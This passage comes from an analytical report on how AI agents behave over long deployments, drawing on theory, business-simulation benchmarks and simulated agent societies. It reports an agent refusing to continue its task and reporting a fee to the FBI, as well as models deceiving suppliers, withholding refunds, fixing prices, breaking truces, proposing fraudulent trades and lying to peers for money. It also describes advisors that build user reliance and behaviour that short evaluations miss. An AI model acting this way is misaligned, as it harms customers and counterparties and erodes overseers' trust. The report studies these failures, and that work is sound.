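Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The advisor tries to maximise the user's approval. Each round it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that builds some. Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance, because a user who already defers to the advisor questions its answers less.

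In the worked example, a reliance-building message immediately lowers the advisor's approval by 0.1. The first such message raises r by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the advisor values each round 5% less than the one before, so the later gains outweigh the initial loss only if at least 15 rounds follow the message. The best strategy therefore never builds reliance in a 15-round session, but does in a 16-round session. If the session had no limit, the formulas imply that the advisor would build reliance for the first 64 rounds and stop when the user was following its advice about 47% of the time.

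An evaluator who tested this advisor in 15-round sessions would see only helpful answers, even though the advisor itself is the same in longer sessions. Oberman concludes that safety evaluations should give the length and memory of a deployment as much weight as the model's dispositions.

The model is also a reason to doubt some common safeguards. Checking messages one at a time fails because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the user can lose from then on, and frequently resetting the user's reliance removes the advisor's reason to build it, but neither measure reverses what the advisor has already changed. If its advice led the user to sell a house in week 2, a reset in week 3 doesn't bring the house back. Both measures also have drawbacks, since a cap limits good advice along with bad,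 and resets lose useful continuity.

These results are purely theoretical. They depend on approval rising with reliance, and on users either following the advice or ignoring it completely, whereas a real person might use it to think of a third plan. Some evidence bears on the first assumption. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where this risk was moderate or severe. The paper also found that a preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes scored riskier answers higher even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless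 ones.

Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some severe cases, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and seemed to send them unchanged. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the mix of users giving feedback or users' trust in AI may have changed. They could see only single conversations, so they can't tell whether any one person came to rely on Claude more over the months. The higher ratings are consistent with Oberman's assumption, but they could also come from people who like being told what to do.

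### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Reliance in Oberman's model is part of a feedback loop, because the advisor's messages change the user who judges its later messages. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a more general machine-learning theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

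In standard machine learning, a developer fits a model to data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that appear when people live with the decisions of a model with parameters θ. Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which in this notation means

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest expected error on D(θₜ)

If retraining returns the same θ, the model is stable, because it already fits the world that it has helped to create.

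Take a shop whose agent wants to forecast the weekly sales of a new tea. It posts one free sample for every packet it expects to sell. Ten regulars buy a packet each week anyway, and each sample brings in e further sales on average. A forecast of x therefore produces sales of 10 + e·x. If the agent uses this week's sales as next week's forecast, its forecasts follow the rule

x′ = 10 + e·x

Starting from a forecast of zero with e = 0.5, sales are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20 because a forecast of 20 produces sales of 20. With e = 1.1, sales are 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and they keep growing until the agent runs out of samples or people to send them to.

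The two shops look the same after one round, since both sell 10 packets in the first week. In the second week their expected sales are 15 and 21, but sales on that scale can easily vary by four or five packets from week to week, so a figure of 18 would fit either shop. By the fourth week the gap is obvious. Replaying recorded sales, like replaying last month's emails, would not show the loop at all.

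The turning point in this example is e = 1. More generally, according to Perdomo and colleagues, retraining settles at a single stable point if e < γ/β. Here e is how far the data move for a given change in the model, γ is a minimum on how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point, and β is a limit on how fast the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes e < 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that even then retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice developers stop when the changes become small.

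If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, as if a forecast of heavy traffic kept drivers off the road and a forecast of light traffic brought them out. The retrained model alternates between two answers forever and is wrong every time.

According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), retraining can also settle at different stable points depending on where it starts. In the shop, suppose the agent stocks a tea only if it expects to sell at least five packets a week, and any tea it stocks sells 12. If its first guess is six, it stocks the tea, sells 12 and keeps stocking it. If its first guess is four, it stocks none, sells none and concludes that nobody wants the tea. In both cases its forecasts then match its data perfectly, so it has no reason to think it made a mistake.

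*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also shows that repeated retraining can settle on a forecast arbitrarily worse than the best one. In its example, a higher forecast makes outcomes more variable without changing their average, μ. Retraining settles on μ because it treats the variability as fixed. The best forecast is μ/(1 + e²), where e measures how strongly the forecast affects variability. It is lower than μ because a lower forecast keeps outcomes steadier. When e is 1, the best forecast is half of μ and has half the expected squared error of the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and best points lie close together if the error grows at a limited rate as outcomes vary, but squared error on an unbounded quantity doesn't meet that condition.

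These theorems concern models that developers retrain, while an agent running a shop usually keeps the same parameters. But if the agent records each week's sales in its notes and plans from them, it goes through the same cycle without retraining.

### Making people easier to predict

The tea agent changes its customers by accident, but a system may also learn to change people because doing so improves its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a program that recommends news can become more accurate either by predicting readers better or by making them easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Such a change can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake. It becomes a problem when developers wanted the program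 to predict readers better and it changed the readers instead.

To see when a program would exploit this, the researchers built a small test. The program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training produced programs that guessed zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs then often learned to guess above 0.5. The objective was the same, but population-based training compared copies over a longer stretch, so it could reward a bad guess that made later guesses easier. In a simulated news site, adding it made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

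As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each program between copies of the environment so that it never stayed to benefit from what it had changed. This worked in the tiny tests but not on the simulated news site. Oberman's proof that short resets remove the incentive to build reliance applies to a much simpler world than the real one, so this failure is a reason to be cautious about relying on resets in practice.

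A language-model agent can get into a loop like this without any training, because the results of its actions become part of the text it reads next. Pan and colleagues described this problem in 2024 as in-context reward hacking, in which a model in use raises its target figure by means its operator wouldn't want. For example, the shop's agent could write a daily advertisement, check how many people click on it, and base the next one on whichever has done best. On day 1 it announces that new teas have arrived. By day 20 it promises that they cure insomnia, although each advertisement was only a little bolder than an earlier one. Testers who asked for a single advertisement would have seen only the announcement.

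In the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues, a single sentence in an agent's own notes changed its next price. An agent that rereads its notes for weeks may still be responding to a sentence it wrote after one unusual day.

### Small errors over many turns

Mistakes can also build up because they take an agent into situations it doesn't know how to handle. The classic analysis is Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. In the situations the expert faced, the program makes a mistake with some small probability ε per step. But the recordings may not show what to do after a mistake, because the expert didn't make any.

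In the worst case, the program never finds its way back. A mistake on the first of H steps then spoils the remaining H − 1 steps, a mistake on the second spoils H − 2, and so on. The expected loss is roughly

ε(H − 1) + ε(H − 2) + … + ε ≈ εH²/2

The loss therefore grows with the square of the length of the task until nearly every turn is bad. If the program always recovers immediately, the loss is only εH. The table shows the expected number of bad turns when the program makes a mistake once in 1,000 turns.

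| Turns | Recovers at once | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,136 |

In a 20-turn test, 98 of 100 runs contain no mistake, so the test provides almost no evidence of what the program does after one. Its ability to recover can matter more than its error rate. If it has even a 10% chance on each turn of noticing the problem and getting back on course, it is off course for about 1% of its turns, however long it runs. Over 2,000 turns, that is about 20 bad turns, compared with 1,136 if it never recovers.

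Later theory shows how much the squared growth depends on the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as H or εH², whichever is smaller, for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and attributes the square to the program's inability to get back on track. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), the square is unavoidable for a program that simply copies the expert if only its error rate is known. But in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show this, a program can match the expert after seeing a single recording. Having the expert correct the program as it acts can also make the growth linear in favourable cases.

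*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that when an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as which file to open, errors grow at most quadratically with the length of the task, and that a different training objective may remove the dependence on length altogether. For continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure does not prevent this.

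This theory only partly fits language-model agents, because developers train them on much more than an expert's recordings, and the agents can read an error message and try again. They are most at risk when a mistake produces no error message. If the shop's agent records a paid bill as unpaid, it will base every later decision about that supplier on a false record that looks just like a true one.

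### The society-wide version

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the ideas of dependence and feedback to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people fairly well partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of this work, people lose that leverage even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another, for instance when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. State support for people who no longer earn wages may create new dependence, because they come to rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The paper compares such a government to states funded by oil, which have less need to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence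 could become effectively irreversible.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether people would lose their economic power at all. Wages might disappear, but people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned. On this view, it is more likely that a few people hold most of the power or that AI systems pursue goals their owners don't share, both familiar risks. The notes also argue that people have time to understand a slow problem and respond to it. One reply is that people can formally own something but lose control of it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he no longer decides how much or what for. But British kings lost their power partly through a civil war and a revolution, which almost everyone would have noticed.

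Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related objection that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out strikes, protests and political conflict. In the tea example, this is like assuming that e stays above 1 however many samples the agent sends out. Opposition could bring e below 1, although Jedlička expects sudden breaks and reversals rather than a smooth return to balance. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since protest and regulation work best while firms and states still need the protesters.

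## What have simulated businesses run for months shown?

Researchers can put an agent in charge of a simulated business and, in a few hours, watch money, stock and mistakes build up over a simulated year. Andon Labs published an early test of this kind, Vending-Bench, and several later ones were designed to fix perceived gaps in it.

### The first Vending-Bench

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. They wanted a job made up of easy steps that was hard only because it was long. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, and instructs a second agent that fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay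 the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock.

When the agent emails a wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about the real firm from the web. A formula determines what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. If a drink normally sells ten bottles a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of 1.5, raising the price by 20% to $2.40 cuts sales by 30%, to seven. The formula then adjusts for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety in the machine, and adds some random noise. It doesn't take past dealings into account, so overcharging everyone in March would not make customers less willing to buy in April.

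One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours through a chat window, covered 67 simulated days and finished with $844. Two models did better on average over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. But Sonnet's worst run made no sales and ended with $476. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, though a single attempt can't confirm that.

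Many of the failed runs began when the agent tried to fill the machine before a delivery had arrived. The supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to restock that morning. The goods arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business was collapsing and announced its closure. When it saw that it was still being charged the $2 fee, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime, then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent one supplier daily legal threats over $272.50 of goods that had in fact arrived, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second.

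Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on running its simulated business at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it used the date on a delivery email to work out that the goods had arrived, and began selling again. In Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation learning, the harm a mistake does also depends on whether the program recovers from it.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents stopped making sales because they ran out of memory. An agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, plus any notes it had saved. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales on day 102, 51 days after its history reached that limit, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before reaching it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the limit was reached and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. When the researchers varied the limit for GPT-4o mini, agents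 that could see more of their history did worse.

### A year with dishonest suppliers

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the $500 starting balance and the daily fee but runs for a full simulated year. According to the *Vending-Bench 2* page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, the new version adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent, deliveries that come late or never, and customers who demand refunds. The agent therefore has to find a supplier it can trust, bargain over the price, pay, deal with delivery problems, set its own prices and answer complaints, repeating this as stock runs low. The score is the bank balance on the last day. Unsold stock no longer counts, so a good agent should stop buying near the end.

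TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. The message count is consistent with the 2,000 turns on Petersson's chart, since each turn contains at least two messages.

The highest score reported by the end of July 2026 was an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, according to TechFeed. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. GPT-5.5 came third of 35 models in April with $7,524, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

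Each of these figures is an average of five runs, so it doesn't show how much the runs varied. If the standard deviation of a model's runs were 20% of its average, the standard error of a five-run average would be about 9%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 could then easily be due to chance, while Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.6 would be about two and a half times its standard error.

According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. Some accounts compare these scores with that figure and call it either a human baseline or the theoretical maximum. But it is an estimate, whereas a person actually achieved the $844 baseline, and a still better strategy might earn more than $63,000. Opus 5 made about 18% of the estimate, or $29 a day instead of $171.

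Newer models do not always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (28 May 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 in a single run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its vending machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes under names such as endgame_plan and ENDGAME_PLAN.

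Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had also scored below Opus 4.7. The benchmark's standard five runs per model would be weak evidence of a small gap. But Andon Labs tested Fable 5 at several levels of reasoning effort, and at every level its runs clustered in roughly the same band, well below Opus 4.7, so the older model's lead is probably real, at least for this simulated business.

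### Several machines at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. In a round on 24 July 2026, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human names, so they could not tell which models they faced. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so when one agent cuts its price, all the others lose sales. Unlike the customers in the first Vending-Bench, the rivals can remember who broke a promise and respond.

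In this setting, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a pricing agreement it had proposed, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 by promising that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days, then charged $2.14 itself.

Some made-up sales figures show why breaking the agreement was tempting. Suppose three agents share 90 sales a day. At $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If Sol drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, about $38 more. If its rivals respond the next day with prices that leave nobody any profit, Sol loses $19.50 for each further day the agreement would have lasted. Breaking the agreement is therefore profitable if it had less than two days left, and Sol had told the others that they would sell out in a couple of days.

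Claude models behaved badly towards suppliers and customers as well as rivals in several versions of the benchmark. According to a summary on the site Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm. It had actually bought from other suppliers and placed only one more order with the firm, but the lie earned it a 40% discount. In its end-of-year notes, it listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

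*GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that by April, Opus 4.7 was still lying to suppliers and refusing refunds, yet it lost to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics. The article relays a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in the result.

In May, Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, although it still fixed prices. In one run it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened to start a price war with agents who undercut an agreed price. When it declined to collude, it was usually to avoid punishment, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds.

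Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but even as a share of all its emails, its attempts at coordination were more than twice as common.

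Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, however much or little harm the misconduct does. That would fit an agent that cares only about its reputation. But Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation, so it may have taken some wrongs less seriously.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs in July, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. Agents could complain to the management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and no action.

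Sol still won the July round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic ties Opus 5's record of $11,182 to this competition, but TechFeed attributes it to the version with a single agent. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, a small fraction of its balance. Sol therefore didn't need to cheat customers to win, but the Arena does little to show what cheating would cost a real business. A shop that ignored almost every complaint for a year might lose more than $109 in sales.

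### Startups and supply chains

By late 2026 researchers had built many other simulated businesses. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, lists simulations of single online stores, a cross-border shop and a group of up to four online stores that share a warehouse. *RetailBench* (2026) covers a supermarket where prices, stock, suppliers and cash flow affect each other. EcoGym puts agents in three different economies for up to 365 simulated days. Two others simulate especially rich reactions: *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which covers a software startup, and *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), which covers a coffee supply chain.

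| Simulation | Length | What reacts | What accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 365 days | Suppliers, customers | Cash, stock |
| Vending-Bench Arena | a year | The same, plus rival agents | The same, plus truces and grudges |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Customers in 26 groups, competitors | Cash, subscribers, product quality, reputation |
| CoffeeBench | 90 days | Five other firms run by AI agents, shoppers | Cash, stock, debts, regular customers |

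In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a company that starts with $1 million and no customers. It writes Python code that queries a database and calls 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising or start research projects. Chen and colleagues avoided using language models as counterparties where they could because, in Vending-Bench, a simulated supplier could reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Instead, each customer subscribes if the product is good enough for its price. Satisfied customers raise the company's reputation, which attracts new customers and spreads between related customer groups.

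Competitors copy the agent's product improvements. For every 10 points of total improvement, they raise the quality that customers expect by 2 to 5 points, which cancels that much of the agent's gain. Improvements aimed at particular groups of customers are harder to copy. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on these in its best run, and Grok 4.20 spent 11%.

Each model played three times. Only Fable 5 (best run $12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million) ever finished with more money than they started with. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. All three runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's sequence of chance events, so much of the difference came from Sol's own choices and their consequences, which looks like path dependence. Because the seed was the same, the results also describe only one version of the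 simulated world.

A simple program with fixed prices and no language model ended with $15.8 million, more than any model. But Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, while each agent had to learn the market as it went. The result shows that a simple plan could have worked, but not that a newcomer could easily have found one.

Two of the most successful runs ended with no customers. Sol had run its customer base down to zero by day 420, and Opus 4.8 had none from the middle of the simulation. Because the score is cash on a known final day, subscribers who remain after that day are worth nothing to the agent. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak company gives up its reputation near the end for the same reason. A real owner would probably object to being left with cash but no customers.

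CoffeeBench has two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each starting with $7,000. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. Agents haggle, buy on credit and return bad goods. They can act at most 20 times a day. One farm delivers reliably, while the other charges less but often delivers late or sends less than was ordered, and the agents have to discover this by dealing with both. Retailers that keep an item in stock gradually gain regular customers for it.

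Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 over three runs and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369. The gap is less than one standard error, so their order could easily reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 came next with $5,577, despite costing nearly four times as much to run as Sonnet 5.5. A rule-based roaster beat three of the eight models, but its results varied widely. Sonnet 5.5 dealt mostly with copies of itself, which may have helped or hindered it.

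Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a revenue target. Astra proposed circular trades, in which two firms sell each other goods at inflated prices. If each sells the other $1,000 worth of coffee for $2,000, both report $2,000 in revenue although neither has gained any money. Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, but other rivals often accepted. Testing Astra only against Sonnet 5.5 would show attempts at fraud but no fraudulent trades, and testing the other rivals alone would show neither.

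### Lost coherence or a reactive world?

The agents in the first Vending-Bench broke down because they lost coherence, the ability to keep an accurate picture of the business and act on it consistently. No counterparty provoked the breakdowns, and the agents would have been fine if they had waited for the delivery.

Opus 4.8's poor results in Vending-Bench 2 seem to have more than one cause. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum to the next level down, with the same suppliers and customers. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's context window. The scaffold then had to replace older text with a summary more than twice as often, and the agent forgot more. That would be a loss of coherence. But paying fraudsters and accepting high prices are failures in dealing with other people, and they could also occur on the first day of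 a short test.

CEO-Bench offers more direct evidence because it varies competition and length separately. Removing the competitors made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation from 500 days to 50, no model they tested finished with more than its starting cash, so length alone can't explain the failures. They conclude that models are weak even at short-term coordination. But 50 days might be too few for anyone to make a profit, because a startup pays for advertising and research weeks before it earns the money back.

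The experiment without competitors doesn't isolate adaptation either. Competitors make the task harder by reacting to the agent and by raising customers' expectations on a fixed schedule, and removing them takes away both effects. Chen and colleagues also tested a competitor that followed only the schedule, which is the relevant comparison, but they did so with only one model. An agent that copes badly with any change would do badly against either kind of competitor.

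Chen and colleagues reduced one source of incoherence with their own scaffold, which clears the agent's history every simulated week and keeps only its instructions and a memory file that the agent edits. Popular open-source scaffolds had not managed the agent's text reliably enough for a 500-day simulation. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer turns per day. A low score may therefore reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

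The choice of counterparty also limits what each simulation can measure. The customers in CEO-Bench follow fixed rules and can't fall for a false promise, so the results are weak evidence of how honest an agent is towards customers. The suppliers in Vending-Bench are played by GPT-4o and can be deceived, but an agent that learns its lies succeed may be learning how GPT-4o behaves, not how real suppliers do. In both simulations, the agent's conduct depends on what the designer has made counterparties able to notice.

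### Long tests and short ones rank models differently

GPT-5.5 did well on short tests and in the vending business. In April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest, it ranked first of 16 models on Toolathlon, which takes about 30 turns, and second of 15 on MCP Atlas, which takes about 10. It ranked third of 35 on Vending-Bench 2. On CEO-Bench, however, its best result placed it 12th of 16. It had $6.6 million partway through that run and finished with $33,000, so a test that stopped earlier would have ranked it among the strongest models.

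The long tests also rank models differently. Fable 5 was well below Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, but on CEO-Bench it earned $12.6 million in its best run, against $70,620 for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 also had the best score of any model on Blueprint-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning built by Andon Labs, which also built Vending-Bench 2. The results of the two business tests may differ because CEO-Bench rewards writing code to analyse data, while Vending-Bench 2 rewards hard bargaining and spotting fraud. Lies that bring discounts also raise the Vending-Bench 2 score. Opus 5 did well while fabricating rival bids, but GPT-5.5 also did well and won the April Arena round with clean tactics.

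The way researchers summarise the runs can also change the ranking. CEO-Bench ranks models by their best run, which favours risk-taking. Only Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, and none of them made a profit. Sol, ranked second, went bankrupt in two runs out of three. An owner with one company and $1 million to lose might reasonably prefer Qwen, which never kept more than $365,000 of it but was still in business on day 500 in every run.

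## What have simulated societies of AI agents shown?

The designer of a simulated business decides what customers and suppliers can notice and remember, whereas every counterparty in a simulated society is a language-model agent with its own memory and aims. Friendships, grudges and reputations can therefore form without a script. But a society has no bank balance to use as a score, so researchers have to decide which of many thousands of events to count.

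### From Smallville to Project Sid

Park and colleagues at Stanford University started this line of work in 2023 with Smallville, a simulated village of 25 agents. Each agent recorded what it saw, ranked the entries by importance and periodically drew general conclusions from them. The agents formed relationships, and their social behaviour looked believable.

In 2024, GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues, studied whether agents that share a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake, come to cooperate and adopt common norms. The same year, Project Sid, by the startup Altera, put large groups of agents into the video game Minecraft, where they took up different occupations and spread cultural habits, including a religion.

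These societies did not last long. According to Akkil and colleagues, Smallville ran for one to seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours of real time, or 12 days inside the game. In both, every agent ran on models from a single company, so neither could show how agents behave among agents running on another company's models.

### Ten agents in a town

Akkil and colleagues at the startup Emergence AI designed Emergence World to run for longer and to mix models from different companies. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The town has New York's real weather, and the agents can read real news and search the web. They have over 120 tools, some of which work only in one place, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote.

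Each agent has three kinds of memory that last for the whole run: a dated record of events, a diary, and a list of relationships that includes how much it trusts each of the others. Its energy falls constantly, and it dies if the energy reaches zero. To recharge, it must go home and spend compute credits, the town's money. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days the agents present their achievements, and their peers vote on who deserves more credits. An agent that wins nothing can ask the others for credits or steal them.

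A proposal passes if 70% of the agents vote for it, and a separate administrator program then carries it out. Proposals can change the constitution, add a tool or delete an agent. In one case, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

Akkil and colleagues ran five of these worlds for 15 days each. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. The fifth world mixed the four models. All five worlds had the same ten roles, rules and starting conditions. The table counts only successful punches, thefts and arson as crimes. The crime totals come from their blog post announcing the study.

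| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Governance | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour, 32 new constitutional articles | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate voting with some dissent, 12 new articles | 5 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | A few proposals, no new articles | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |
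| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most voting, with approval near 55%, 15 new articles | 12 |

The crime totals partly reflect how long the agents survived. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's committed 683 in 15, but the rate was roughly 4.6 per agent per day in both worlds. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, which is poor evidence of restraint because they did too little even to survive.

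In the Claude world, agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, reputation scores and a rule that research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues regard the 98% approval rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting rules may exaggerate the agreement. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal passes as soon as six others back it, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. Some agents who disagreed may have found the vote already closed.

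### Zero crimes and 18 lies

Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions in the five worlds and flag deception, because agents can lie without a special tool and counting tool calls would not detect it. They then checked every flag against the records of payments, votes and proposals.

Akkil and colleagues could confirm 39 of the 81 flags. Fourteen were false alarms, some of them true accusations of theft or arson that the classifier had mistaken for fabrications. Another 17 concerned claims that no record could confirm or refute, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. The remaining 11 came from Claude agents that had deliberately spread false claims to test how other agents would respond. The researchers set these aside because the agents had declared the experiments and the simulated world's laws rewarded such tests.

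The Claude world therefore had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, all 18 of them about money. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the ledger showed that it still had some.

The counts make the differences between worlds look clearer than they are. One lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and all 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Claude's agents also had more time to lie. Their 18 lies amount to 0.12 per agent per day, compared with about 0.10 for Grok's four. Lies about money are also easy to confirm because the ledger records every transfer, whereas half of the Gemini world's 16 flags concerned claims that nobody could check.

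A model with a perfect record on violence and theft did lie to get money from its peers. An evaluator who counted only forbidden actions would have missed this. It's less clear that the lies broke a rule. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but elsewhere define their category for lies as acts that break no explicit rule. The warnings they reproduce from the agents' instructions are about violence and theft.

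Other agents could perhaps have caught the liars, since every agent's instructions showed a credit bracket for each of its neighbours. A counterparty's long memory only helps to check dishonesty if the counterparty consults the record when deciding whom to trust.

The audit also found that agents proposed corrupt deals far more often than they completed them. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. In one of the trades, the agent that received the credits returned them.

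### Does safety belong to the population?

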